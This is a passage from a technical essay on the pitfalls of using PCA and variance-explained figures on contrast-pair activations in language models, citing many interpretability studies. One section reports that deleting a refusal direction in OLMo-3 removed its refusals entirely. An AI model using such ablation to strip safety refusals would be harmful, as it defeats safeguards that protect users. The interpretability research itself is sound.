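In that example the topics differed within each pair. More surprisingly, content can end up in the first component even when it is word for word the same on both sides. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed this with film reviews in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Each prompt contained a review and ended by calling its sentiment "positive" in one text of the pair and "negative" in the other. Like Burns and colleagues, they normalized each side separately to remove the constant difference between the two labels, then ran PCA on what remained. The first component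 separated favourable reviews from unfavourable ones well.

They then added the word "Banana" to the end of both texts in a random half of the pairs, and "Shed" to both texts in the other half. In Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, the first component's accuracy on sentiment fell to chance (50%), and the component now separated the Banana pairs from the Shed pairs. Contrast-consistent search often did the same, depending on its random initialization. A classifier trained on the correct labels still worked well, so the activations still contained the sentiment, but it was no longer the most prominent feature of the differences.

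The added word should have cancelled, and the part of the activation that depends only on that word did. What remained was an interaction, a part of $B(x)$ that depends on the label and the added word together. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, gave an explanation along these lines, and a simplified version fits in two equations. Let $s$ be $+1$ for the label "positive" and $-1$ for "negative", let $t$ be $+1$ for a favourable review and $-1$ for an unfavourable one, and let $w$ be $+1$ for Banana and $-1$ for Shed. Suppose the activation is

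$$w\,b + s\,p + s t\,k + s w\,g,$$

where $b$, $p$, $k$ and $g$ are perpendicular vectors. Subtracting the negative text from the positive one gives

$$d = 2p + 2t\,k + 2w\,g.$$

The word's own vector $b$ is already gone, and normalization removes $p$, the constant effect of the label. The other two terms, $g$ and $k$, remain, and the first principal component follows the longer one. If $g$ is twice as long as $k$, that component explains 80% of the variance but is useless for judging the review.

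The product $st$ is $+1$ exactly when the label is correct, so the feature the researchers wanted was itself an interaction between the label and the shared text. Any method of pairing that removed every interaction would remove this one too. Laurito and colleagues cite evidence that language models store combinations of unrelated features, which could include one as pointless as "the label is positive and the last word is Banana".

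Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that "banana" is an artificial distraction, so they tried a more natural one. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews, and stated her opinion, which was chosen at random and was the same in both texts of a pair. The first component then predicted Alice's opinion but not the actual sentiment. The model might be representing Alice's beliefs, but Farquhar and colleagues pointed out that the feature might only register whether the final "positive" or "negative" matches the word in her opinion. That would be the product $sw$ again, with her opinion in place of the added word.

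A version of the T5 model trained to follow instructions showed the effect clearly only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times. In another test, the prompt described Alice as disliking capitalism and always giving wrong answers about companies, but didn't include her answer to the question. Almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search matched the answer she would give, while PCA mostly matched the correct one.

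### What has followed

Laurito and colleagues repeated these experiments with other models and proposed a remedy. They average the two activations in each pair, cluster the pairs by these averages, and normalize each cluster separately. In the equations above, averaging the two sides cancels every term with an $s$ and leaves only $w\,b$, so the clusters separate Banana from Shed without using information about which answers are correct. Within the Banana cluster, $w$ is always $+1$, so the interaction $2w\,g$ is the same in every pair, and subtracting the cluster's average removes it.

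In the random-word test on Mistral-7B, this raised the first component's accuracy on sentiment from 51% to 81%, compared with 94% for a classifier trained on labels. With Alice's opinion in the prompt, it barely changed the first component's accuracy (68% before and 69% after) but raised that of contrast-consistent search from 56% to 77%. The original problem was also milder than Farquhar and colleagues had found. Alice's opinion misled only a few of the probes on Mistral-7B, and the experiment about companies didn't replicate on any of three models. The random-word result looks solid, but the strength of the opinion effect depends a lot on the model.

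Clustering also can't help when the shared wording changes the concept itself. On a set of common misconceptions, the first component was 66% accurate with a plain prompt and 79% accurate with instructions to read each claim literally, and clustering changed neither figure.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, questioned the use of absolute variance. To examine why contrast-consistent search works, they first trained its probes for confidence alone. The probes' directions had an average cosine of more than 0.5 with the first principal component of the activations. Training for confidence therefore pulled the probes towards high-variance directions, whether or not those directions represented the concept.

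They argue that the two sides of a pair should have opposite values along a good direction, judged relative to how much activations vary along it. Exact opposites sum to zero, so they look for directions in which the sums are small compared with the activations themselves. This leads to an eigenvalue problem that can be solved directly, without a random starting point.

On statements about cities, with Llama-2-7B activations taken at the final full stop, the first principal component of the differences was 51% accurate, while both versions of the new method reached 99%. On Amazon reviews, the first component was 53% accurate and the new method 93%. At the answer word, one token earlier, PCA did as well as the new method on both datasets. The concept was easy to read at the full stop too, but something else had more variance there. The eigenvalues also help show whether a dataset isolates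 a single feature that flips within each pair. Schouten and Bloem found that the datasets on which contrast-consistent search is unreliable don't isolate such a feature.

### Word length in Gemma

PCA can find a confound that nobody planted. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for more relations like king–queen, such as the step from a country to its capital, where Austria to Vienna should be roughly parallel to Switzerland to Bern.

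In the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the expected shapes were badly distorted. The first principal component of the differences between paired words mainly tracked the difference in length between the two words' last tokens. "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words in the example, so the difference vector for its pair pointed in a different direction from the other pair's. Someone who saw only how much variance this component explained might have mistaken it for the relation between the paired words.

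Word length is presumably most prominent in the first layer, where the model has done little to combine words into meanings. Li and colleagues found that different relations were easier to separate in the middle layers. But they could not always tell what the distracting directions represented, so a researcher can't rely on listing the likely confounds and checking each one.

Their remedy was linear discriminant analysis, which looks for directions where groups differ a lot compared with the variation inside each group. Here a group is a relation, such as country to capital. Length varies widely within every relation, so the analysis gives it little weight. After the analysis, the differences formed much tighter clusters. The method requires several labelled relations, just as Contrastive Covariance Steering requires several labelled concepts.

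### Subtracting a background

When labels are scarce, a comparison dataset may be enough. Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, designed a version of PCA that looks for variation in a target dataset that is missing from a background dataset. If $C_X$ is the covariance of the target and $C_Y$ that of the background, it takes the leading eigenvectors of

$$C_X - \alpha\, C_Y.$$

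With $\alpha = 0$ this is ordinary PCA on the target. As $\alpha$ grows, the method more heavily penalizes directions where the background varies, and in the limit it is restricted to directions where the background doesn't vary.

They demonstrated it on 5,000 images of handwritten zeros and ones over photographs of grass. The first two ordinary principal components captured the grass, so the zeros and ones overlapped. With other grass photographs as the background dataset and $\alpha = 2$, the zeros and ones separated into two clusters. Photographs of bicycles or the sky worked about as well, so the background dataset didn't have to match closely.

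For contrast pairs, a suitable background would be pairs that differ in the same incidental ways but not in the concept, such as two equally favourable reviews of the same hotel in different words. Suppose topic and wording contribute a variance of 4 along one direction in both the target and the background, and the concept contributes a variance of 2 along another direction in the target only. The first component of ordinary PCA is then the topic-and-wording direction. Contrastive PCA subtracts $\alpha$ times the background variance, which leaves $4 - 4\alpha$ along that direction and 2 along the concept direction, so its first component is the concept direction once $\alpha$ exceeds one half.

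The background must contain the confound but not the concept. If the favourable reviews in the example were not equally favourable, the background would also vary along the concept, and the method would penalize the concept. An interaction such as the one in the Banana experiment exists only when the label changes. Pairs of texts with the same label but different wording would contain none of it, so subtracting their covariance would not remove it.

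Contrastive PCA also uses only the scatter around the mean, because Abid and colleagues centre both datasets first. In the example with a 90% share and a cosine of one third, it would therefore find neither the topic nor the concept. Contrastive Covariance Steering avoids this because its scatter matrix includes the displacement $\delta_c$ as well as the covariance.

A high share after contrastive PCA would not establish how many dimensions the concept has either. The matrix $C_X - \alpha C_Y$ can have negative eigenvalues, so the largest eigenvalue divided by the sum of all of them is no longer a share of a total and can exceed 100%. The leading direction also depends on $\alpha$. Abid and colleagues recommend trying about 40 values from 0.1 to 1,000 and keeping a few that give clearly different results. This is sensible for exploring data, but the same pairs can then yield several different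 first components.

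## How do vector lengths and outlier dimensions distort the figure?

Even in pairs without confounds, a few pairs can decide the result, because long difference vectors count for more than short ones. If $\theta_i$ is the angle between the difference $d_i$ and the first component $v$, then $(d_i \cdot v)^2 = \lVert d_i \rVert^2 \cos^2\theta_i$, and the uncentred variance share is

$$\frac{\sum_i \lVert d_i \rVert^2 \cos^2\theta_i}{\sum_i \lVert d_i \rVert^2}.$$

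The quantity $\cos^2\theta_i$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the difference for pair $i$ lines up with $v$. The share is the average of $\cos^2\theta_i$ over all pairs, weighted by the squared length of each difference. A difference ten times as long as another therefore counts a hundred times as much.

### Five pairs out of a hundred

Suppose a researcher has 100 pairs. In 95 of them, the difference has length 1 and is nearly perpendicular to all the others. In the remaining 5, the difference has length 10 and lies along one shared line. The total squared length is 95 + 500 = 595, and the line accounts for 500 of it, or about 84%. The other 95 pairs have almost nothing to do with that line, but most readers would take the 84% to mean that the concept has one dimension. If the researcher scales every difference to length 1, the line's share falls to about 5%.

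Applying the participation ratio formula to these squared lengths instead of to component variances gives about 7. The 100 pairs are therefore equivalent to about seven equally weighted ones.

The difference of means is also sensitive to long differences, but less so, because each pair contributes in proportion to its length rather than its squared length. If the five long differences all point the same way, they add up to 50 units, while the 95 short ones mostly cancel and add up to about 10. The average then has a cosine of about 0.98 with the line. The first component and the average can therefore agree almost perfectly because the same five pairs determine both.

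Bolukbasi et al. and Zou et al. avoided this problem by scaling each difference to length 1. But if the two texts in a pair barely differ in the concept, their difference is short and mostly noise, and scaling gives it as much weight as the difference from the clearest pair. It is safest to compute the share with and without scaling and see whether it changes much.

Differences in vector length sometimes have little effect on the axis. Vicidomini took the first component of unscaled differences as a truth axis, then refitted it with every difference scaled to length 1. In four small Qwen and Llama models, the cosine between the old and new axes was 0.966 to 0.984. Scaling raised the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one, in every model, but by no more than 0.016.

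The design of his pairs probably helped, because the two sentences differ in a single content word and he read the activations at the full stop that ends both, which left little to make some differences much longer than others. He checked the axis's direction and accuracy, but not the share of variance explained, which could still have changed. If the long differences line up with the axis better than the short ones do, scaling lowers the share without changing the axis's direction.

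### A few enormous activations

Scaling a difference changes its length but not its direction. Language models have some unusual directions in activation space, and if most of every difference lies along one of them, the share of variance explained stays high after scaling.

One reason is anisotropy, the tendency of activations to cluster around a few directions. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, computed the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen activations in 21 models. It ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 at the layers they focused on, whereas vectors spread evenly across directions would average close to zero. Much of this similarity can come from an offset that all activations share, which centring removes.

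Centring does not remove massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions, often the first token of a text. Early layers produce them, and they make the token an attention sink, meaning that later layers attend to it heavily whatever its content. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the centred variance massive activations account for, and found that the first component held between 70% and 99.9% of it in the middle layers of ten models.

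They followed the figure through every layer of Pythia-160M, a small model with 12 layers numbered from 0, and through three untrained copies with random weights:

| Where the activation comes from | Trained model | Untrained copies |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 5.0% | 4.5–4.9% |
| Layer 1 | 21.0% | 4.2–4.9% |
| Layer 2 | 59.4% | 3.9–5.0% |
| Layer 3 | 92.7% | 3.8–4.9% |
| Layer 7 | 90.8% | 4.1–4.4% |
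| Layer 10 | 45.4% | 4.0–4.5% |
| Layer 11 (the last) | 64.0% | 4.1–4.4% |
| After final normalization | 6.0% | 3.9–4.1% |

The untrained copies stay near 5% throughout, so training created the dominant component. The last two rows show the effect of final normalization, which brings all activations to a similar scale just before the model turns them into predictions. This single step lowers the share from 64% to 6%, so researchers would reach very different conclusions about how many dimensions the model uses depending on whether they read activations just before or just after it.

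The dominant component mostly tracks the length of the activation. In the larger Pythia-1.4B, an activation's position along this component correlated at more than 0.999 with its length. A few very long vectors can produce this, as five long differences did in the example above. In Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8% of activations that were more than 20 times as long as the median, and the first component's share at layer 7 fell from 99.7% to 2.9%. To account for that much of the variance, these few activations must lie roughly 200 times as far from the others as a typical activation lies from the average.

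A direction can account for nearly all the variance and still be almost useless for reading concepts. Delisle and Tan trained probes on four text classification tasks, covering sentiment, news topics and emotions. The probes averaged 79.2% accuracy on the full activations of Pythia-160M, and the same with the first component removed. On the first component alone, they averaged 38.6%, about what guessing would give.

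Both models still depend on the direction. When the researchers replaced each activation's value along it with the overall average, the prediction loss of Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 2.6 to 8.4, while doing the same to a random direction made almost no difference. In Llama-3.1-8B the loss rose from 2.6 to 4.6, but it didn't rise at all when they used the average for that token position instead. The information Llama uses from this direction therefore seems to depend on a token's position and hardly at all on what the text is about.

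Other uses of "variance explained" have the same problem. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds activations from a small number of learned directions, and researchers often judge it by the share of variance it recovers. Let $w$ be the first component's share of the variance. If the autoencoder gets that component right, all of its error falls in the remaining $1 - w$, so

$$\frac{\text{fraction missed outside the first component}}{\text{fraction missed overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w}.$$

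In Qwen-2.5-7B, $w$ is 99.89% and the ratio is about 890. The autoencoders that Delisle and Tan trained on this model explained 99.96% of the total variance but failed to explain 33% of the variance outside the first component.

### When subtraction removes an outlier

All these figures describe activations, whereas a contrast-pair analysis uses differences between them. Let $o$ be the outlier direction, scaled to length one, and let $\alpha_+$ and $\alpha_-$ be the amounts of it on the two sides of a pair. The difference then contains

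$$(\alpha_+ - \alpha_-)\,o.$$

The outlier cancels when the two amounts are equal, however large they are. They are exactly equal at the first token if both texts begin with the same token, because later tokens can't affect that activation in a left-to-right language model. They are approximately equal when the researcher takes both activations at the same kind of ordinary token, such as a closing full stop, in sentences of the same form.

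Averaging activations over a whole text can reintroduce the outlier into the difference. Suppose the first token's activation extends 1,000 units along $o$, and one text has 20 tokens while the other has 25. Their averages contain 50 and 40 units of the outlier, so the difference contains 10. If the concept shifts activations by 5 units in a perpendicular direction, the outlier supplies 100 of the 125 units of squared length. The first component is then $o$, with a share of 80%, and it reflects only the difference in token counts.

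Leaving out the first token solves this in some models. Delisle and Tan found that it cut the first component's share of activation variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share only fell from 99.9% to 99.7%, so that model must also have outliers at later positions. Pythia-1.4B stayed above 90% as well. The large drop in Llama depended on the special token that normally opens a text. Without that token, the share was still 91% after the first position was left out. In models with outliers at later positions, one text in a pair can have an outlier at the token where the researcher reads the activation while the other text does not. A single such pair could easily outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones.

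Anisotropy can also affect differences between activations at ordinary tokens. If all activations point in nearly the same direction, changing the length of one moves it mostly along that direction. If two activations are about 100 units long and one is 5% longer than the other, their difference includes about 5 units along the shared direction, whatever caused the extra length. If the positive text tends to produce longer activations, this component has the same sign in most pairs, so it also appears in the average difference.

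A simple check is to compare the first component of the differences with the first component of ordinary activations at the same layer. If the two point in nearly the same direction, the high share of variance probably comes from the model's outlier direction and may have little to do with the concept.

### Ninety-eight per cent of the variance in two dimensions

Holmström and colleagues show that an analysis can go badly wrong if it keeps only the leading principal components. They compared four ways of measuring how much a model uses the same internal representations for different languages. One method keeps enough components to cover 98% of the variance, fits a statistical model to each language's tokens in that smaller space, and counts how many tokens fit another language's model better than their own language's. A high count is supposed to mean that the languages share their representations.

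In every high-scoring model, two dimensions were enough to explain 98% of the variance at the layer where the score peaked, whether the activations had 1,024 numbers or 5,120. Lowering the threshold to 90% did not change which models scored high and which scored low. The researchers then trained probes to tell which of ten languages a token came from. At the high-scoring layers, probes restricted to the retained components did no better than chance, while probes on the discarded remainder were right 96% to 99% of the time. The languages appeared mixed together because the method had discarded the information that distinguished them.

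It also made the opposite mistake with the multilingual model XGLM-4.5B, where covering 98% of the variance took 1,702 dimensions. XGLM scored 0.03, the same as a model trained almost entirely on English. Yet when the researchers fine-tuned XGLM on English tasks and tested it in other languages, it did much better than the English model. A measure based on each token's nearest neighbours in the full activation space ranked the 21 models far more accurately. Its rank correlation with performance across languages was 0.90, compared with 0.52 for the method that starts with PCA.

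Massive activations are a likely cause of the two-dimensional result. Delisle and Tan traced the dominant component in Qwen3-8B, one of the high-scoring models, to less than 1% of the tokens. If massive activations are the cause, "98% of the variance in two dimensions" mainly reflects a few unusual tokens and is little evidence about the other 99%.

### Concepts in directions with little variance

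The language probes worked in directions that PCA had ranked as negligible. As with the restaurant and film reviews, a small gap is enough to separate two classes if there is little scatter along the same direction. Suppose the activations in each class have a standard deviation of 0.1 along some direction, and the class means lie 0.4 apart on it. If the scatter is bell-shaped, a threshold halfway between the means classifies about 98% of activations correctly. The variance along the direction is 0.05, so if the total variance is 100, the direction accounts for 0.05% of it.

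In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) argue that concepts tend to lie in such quiet directions. They tested 17 models on 27 concepts defined by word pairs, such as verb endings and translations, and took the difference of means at the final layer for each concept. They compared these directions with the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token in the vocabulary and turns the final activation into a score for each token. They ranked directions by how much the rows vary along them.

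Their score compares two running totals down this ranking, the variance covered so far and the share of the concept direction's squared length covered so far. The score is negative when the concept's total lags behind the variance total, which means the concept lies mostly in low-variance directions. It was negative in all 17 models, averaging −0.28.

That result is weaker than it looks, because random directions also score below zero. A random direction spreads its squared length evenly, while the variance is concentrated at the top of the ranking. If the top tenth of directions holds 40% of the variance, a random direction has only about 10% of its squared length there, which pulls its score down. Acharya and colleagues found that random directions scored between −0.16 and −0.28 in these models. Concepts leaned further towards low variance than matched random directions did in 13 of the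 17 models, and the average difference across all 17 was 0.08. The exceptions were two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE.

Subtraction alone could produce this pattern, since it cancels whatever two words share, and shared content may well have high variance. The researchers therefore repeated the test with sparse autoencoder features and with probes, neither of which involves subtraction, and again got negative scores. But they compared these scores with zero, not with the scores of random directions. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe directions scored −0.185 and random directions scored −0.175, which gives little reason to think that probes favour low-variance directions more than chance would.

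The ranking also depends on which vectors' variance is measured. It uses the rows of the unembedding matrix, but activations could vary a lot along a direction in which those rows vary little. When Acharya and colleagues built the same kind of concept directions from the matrix rows themselves, the directions tended to have high variance in the four models for which they ran a comparison with random word pairs.

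Their test of grammar supports a more modest conclusion, that variance, at least as they measured it, was a poor guide to how much information a probe could extract. They trained probes to identify a word's part of speech from only the top tenth of directions, which held 26% to 40% of the variance, or only the bottom tenth, which held about 2%. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 64% with the top tenth and 63% with the bottom tenth. Across eight models the gap never exceeded about 5 percentage points, and in two Qwen 2.5 models the bottom tenth did slightly better. Probes on the full activations were 78% to 86% accurate, so neither tenth alone was enough to match them.

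*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured the variance of the activations themselves in OLMo-3, an open model. It took the difference between the mean activations for requests the model refuses and requests it answers, then compared the variance along this direction with the variance of the other dimensions. The direction's variance was at percentile 0.0. Deleting the direction still cut the refusal rate from 25% to zero, and it left the model's moral judgements almost unchanged.

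The same contrast in the base model gave a direction at about the 37th percentile, and directions for moral content had ordinary or high variance. The low percentile therefore seems to come from the refusal mechanism that later training added, not from the topic of harmful requests. The refusal signal in GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, was also in the lowest tenth at all four token positions that carried it.

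Running PCA on ordinary OLMo-3 activations and keeping only the leading components would probably discard the refusal direction. A contrast-pair analysis could still find it easily, because refused and answered requests differ along it by construction. A direction can therefore account for a large share of the variance in the differences but almost none of the variance in the activations.

In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of facts in sequence, each about different people with made-up names, and tested whether its activations showed when it had learned about someone. A probe distinguished names in the first set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, including names the probe had not been trained on. In a simpler version with two sets, the leading principal components each explained less than 10% of the variance and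 didn't separate early names from late ones.

The researchers also averaged the activations for each of the six sets and ran PCA on the six averages. The first component explained 72% of the variance and the second another 10%, which makes the order of training look almost one-dimensional. But the plane through these two components held only 1.13% of the variance of the individual activations. Averaging over thousands of names had removed nearly everything else. (With only six averages, the first centred component must also hold at least 20%.)

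### Choosing a scale

One response to both errors is to measure each direction against its ordinary variation, as Schouten and Bloem did in their search for directions that flip within pairs. Suppose ordinary activations have a variance of 10,000 along an outlier direction and 0.01 along a low-variance direction. If the pair differences have an average squared length of 99 along the outlier direction and 1 along the low-variance direction, the outlier direction is the first component, with a 99% share. Dividing each squared length by the ordinary variance gives about 0.01 for the outlier direction and 100 for the low-variance direction, whose share is now 99.99%. Both calculations suggest a single dimension for the same pairs, but the two directions are perpendicular.

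We can't tell from the model's behaviour which scale is right, because of the rescaling problem that Burns and colleagues recognised. Dividing by ordinary variance also magnifies estimation errors in the directions where that variance is smallest. With fewer activations than dimensions, some directions have an estimated variance of exactly zero, which makes the division impossible. Analysts usually add a small constant to every variance to prevent this, but the share of variance explained then depends partly on that constant.

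## Can the reading position turn a concept into a single token?

A text of twenty tokens produces twenty activations at each layer, and most contrast-pair analyses use only one of them. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the standard recipes for both the difference of means and PCA as using the last token's activation by default. This is sensible because, in a left-to-right model, only that activation can draw on the whole text. But it also depends heavily on two individual tokens. It starts as the embedding of the last token, and the final layer turns it into a prediction of the next one. If either token differs in the same way between the two sides of every pair, it adds the same vector to every difference in activations.

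As a rough model, write the difference at the reading position as

$$d_i = t_i + c_i + o_i,$$

where $t_i$ comes from the token just read, $c_i$ from the concept and $o_i$ from the token about to be written. Take the earlier template pairs, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", and suppose the researcher reads the last word. Then $t_i$ is the same in every pair. Let it have length 4, let $o_i$ be zero, and let the concept add 2 units along one of ten perpendicular directions, all equally common. The first component holds 82% of the squared length. Without $t_i$ it would hold 10%.

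The effect is most extreme at the embedding layer. In most current models, an activation there is just the token's own vector, so "happy" minus "sad" is the same in every pair and the uncentred share is exactly 100%, even though the model has not yet computed anything about the sentence.

### The word just read

For his truth experiments, Vicidomini took sentence pairs from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements with true and false endings. The two sentences in a pair differ only in how they end, as in "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". He measured everything twice, once with a full stop after the final word and once without. With the full stop, the last token is the same in both sentences and $t_i$ is zero, whereas without it the last token is the word that makes the sentence true or false.

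Vicidomini read truth from the activations in two ways, using either the first component of the differences or a probe that could use every direction. With the full stop, the probe's AUC was 0.094 higher on average. Without it, the average gap was only 0.016; the gap was zero in one model, and in another the first component did slightly better than the probe. A researcher who left out the full stop would therefore have concluded that one direction holds nearly all the readable information about truth, even though the probe found a good deal more in other directions when the full stop was included.

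At the embedding layer, the two activations are identical when both sentences end in a full stop, so the AUC must be 0.500. Without the full stop, the AUC averaged 0.534 across six models (range 0.480 to 0.549), so the final words alone weakly predicted which sentence was true.

Vicidomini's explanation is that the final word occupies a single direction of embedding space. His data don't fit this well, because the final words change from pair to pair, unlike "happy" and "sad" in the template, and an AUC of 0.534 is barely better than guessing. Another possibility is that the later layers register how well each word matched the model's prediction. A false ending is usually less expected than a true one, whatever the fact, so this difference could produce one strong direction shared by all the pairs. A gap can also shrink because the probe gets worse as well as because the axis gets better.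 The comparison shows that the reading position matters a lot, but the reason is less certain.

A small gap can occur even when the position is well chosen. With the full stop in place, the gap ranged from 0.007 to 0.150 across fourteen models. The final word can still have an influence, because attention can copy the identity of "star" or "planet" to the full stop. So $t_i$ is zero only at the embedding layer, and a similar term can appear in later layers.

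### The word about to be written

Each token has an output vector, its row of the unembedding matrix, so adding a vector to the final activation raises some tokens' scores and lowers others. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) examined steering vectors trained to improve reasoning. Those at the last layer mostly raised the probability of one opening word, "To" in a Qwen model and "Step" in a Llama model, mainly at the first token of the answer. Putting that word at the start of the answer instead recovered a substantial part of the accuracy gain, and in one comparison it did better than the vector.

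In Llama, the vector's cosine with any single token's output vector was at most 0.12, which someone looking for a close match in the vocabulary would probably have dismissed. These vectors came from training, not contrast pairs, but they show that what looks like a reasoning direction can work largely by choosing a first word.

Refusal seems especially prone to this problem, because models tend to refuse in stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, asked whether these repeated openings help explain why refusal looks so low-dimensional. He read activations from OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct, an open model with one billion parameters, at the position where it predicts the first token of its reply.

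His argument begins with how training changes that prediction. Let $h$ be the last-layer activation, $w_k$ the output vector of token $k$, and $p_k$ the probability the model gives to that token. If the desired refusal begins with token $r$, the loss on the first token is $-\log p_r$, and its gradient with respect to the activation is

$$g = -w_r + \sum_k p_k w_k.$$

Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the activation towards $w_r$, the output vector of the desired opening, and away from the average output vector under the model's current predictions. If every refusal in the training data begins with "I", then $w_r$ is the same for a request about malware as for one about poisons. The two pushes are then nearly parallel, unless the model's predictions for the two requests differ a lot.

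To see how the mix of openings affects the number of dimensions, Labunets arranged the desired first tokens in a matrix $E$. Each of the $N$ refusals has a row, each token in the vocabulary has a column, and each row contains a single 1 in the column of its opening token. If token $k$ opens $c_k$ of the refusals, then $E^\top E$ is a diagonal matrix with the counts $c_k$ on its diagonal. The total squared length is $N$, and the largest component holds $\max_k c_k$ of it, so

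$$\text{stable rank of } E = \frac{N}{\max_k c_k} = \frac{1}{\text{frequency of the commonest opening}}.$$

The uncentred variance share is therefore the frequency of the most common opening. If 60 of 80 refusals begin with "I", the share is 75% and the stable rank is 1.33. If all 80 do, the share is 100%. If there are 16 equally common openings, it is about 6%. The calculation doesn't use the topics of the harmful requests.

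This result concerns the training targets, which are several steps removed from the activations of a trained model. Training adjusts weights, and the weights move each activation in a way that depends on the prompt. The training signal also has to pass back through the layers. Labunets proves that if every example passed through the same invertible linear map, the stable rank could change by a factor of at most the square of the map's condition number, which is the ratio between the most and the least it stretches any direction. But a condition number of 10 would allow a hundredfold change, and real models don't apply the same map to every prompt, so the case for trained models depends on the experiments.

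The first experiment compared refusal activations with training updates on 60 harmful prompts from each of seven datasets. Labunets subtracted the average activation for harmless prompts from the activation for each harmful prompt. The average of these refusal differences is the usual difference of means. He also took one tiny training step on the first token of each refusal, recorded how the activation moved, and restored the weights. The two sets had similar stable ranks, roughly 1 to 3 out of a possible 60. Steps towards refusals moved activations along the refusal direction, while steps towards compliant answers or random English words moved them the opposite way.

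The main axis of the updates only partly matched the refusal direction. At layer 7, one of the layers where the refusal direction has the most effect, their average cosine was 0.56, ignoring sign. With the averages removed, the remaining directions at that layer overlapped about as well for random English words as for refusals. These stable ranks are also uncentred, so they are low partly because the harmful prompts all lie on the same side of the harmless ones.

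Next, Labunets paired the same 80 harmful prompts, which the model normally refuses with a reply starting with "I", with short refusals drawn from pools that had 1 to 16 different first tokens. As the pool grew, the stable rank of the gradients rose at every layer from 7 to 15, and it was about twice as high at layer 7 as at layer 15. This confirms the argument about gradients, but it can't show that the refusal differences change, because the model and the prompts stayed the same.

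To do that, he selected sets of 80 prompts that varied in how many different ways the dataset's recorded refusals began, from 1 to 16. The refusal differences had higher stable rank in sets with more varied openings, but only in the middle and late layers. However, prompts that received different refusals may also have differed in topic or style. The model's own refusals to these prompts began in far fewer ways than the recorded ones, so the upcoming token is less likely to explain the whole increase.

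The last experiment avoids this problem by keeping the prompts the same. Labunets took 40 harmless chemistry questions, fine-tuned separate copies of the model to refuse them with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 equally common openings, and stopped each copy once it refused at least 60% of the time. The more openings a copy had learned, the higher the stable rank of its refusal differences, again mostly in the middle and late layers. Since the questions stayed the same, the number of dimensions changed because of how the model had learned to begin its answer.

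This is good evidence that repeated openings can make refusal look simpler, though it comes from one small model and a few dozen English prompts per experiment. Labunets computed the losses on the first token only, so the rest of the refusal could not add other directions. Ordinary safety training covers the whole reply and often uses other methods too.

The same request is represented differently at an earlier position, as we would expect if the upcoming token matters this much. Reblitz-Richardson computed a harmful-minus-harmless direction at the instruction itself in GPT-OSS-20B. It cleanly separated harmful from harmless requests, but its cosine with the refusal direction, read at a later position, was only 0.16. Someone who read only the later position could easily mistake the refusal direction for the model's whole representation of harm.

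### The answer label

Multiple-choice questions make the next token even more predictable. For steering, Panickssery and colleagues used questions with two options, (A) and (B), and read the activation at the letter of the chosen answer. If the answer that shows the behaviour were always (A), every difference would contain the vector for "A" minus the vector for "B".

The usual precaution is to shuffle the options. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, made each letter the positive answer equally often, and did the same for "Yes" and "No" in the datasets that used them. This works for the average but not for PCA. Like the topic in the earlier example, the letter difference points one way in half of the pairs and the opposite way in the other half, so it cancels in the average but still adds to the scatter. If the concept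 has length 1 and the letter difference has length 3 in a perpendicular direction, the first component is the letter direction, with an uncentred share of 90%. A high variance share computed from shuffled multiple-choice pairs may therefore reflect the answer letters rather than the concept.

Tan and colleagues used the average, and letters still affected their results. They tested 40 datasets on a Llama 2 and a Qwen 1.5 chat model. In many datasets, the steering vector moved the model towards the positive answer more easily when that answer had a particular letter. This letter was (B) in a dataset about corrigibility and (A) in one about self-awareness. In some datasets, the letter and the choice of "Yes" or "No" accounted for much of the variation in how well steering worked across questions. In several datasets, steering moved the model the wrong way on almost half of the questions.

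They suspected that the vectors had picked up features of the format. That may be right, since the model could represent the concept differently at an "A" than at a "B", and shuffling doesn't remove such an interaction. But the model could also be easier to move towards one letter, even with a vector that contains no format features. Their experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

Sometimes researchers can't balance the labels because the model almost never gives one of them. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. In one test, the model got all 4,957 contradictions wrong because it answered "entailment" almost every time. For example, it accepted that if Alice is married to Bob, then Alice is married to Alice.

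Yuan and Vlachos built a steering vector from the model's average activations on 100 contradictions that it got right after seeing worked examples, minus its average activations on 100 that it got wrong. Although both groups contained only contradictions, the right answers all ended on the word "contradiction" and the wrong ones on "entailment", so the vector also contained the difference between the two labels. When they added it only on questions whose correct answer was "contradiction", accuracy rose to 100%, which looks as if the model's reasoning had been repaired.

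They then applied a four-step transfer check:

1. Find related kinds of question that the model already answers with at least 95% accuracy.
2. Add the vector on all of these questions, without selecting the ones where it should help.
3. Measure the accuracy again and count which wrong answers appear.
4. If accuracy holds up, treat the vector as a repair. If it collapses and the new errors are nearly all the label that the vector favours, treat it as a bias towards that label.

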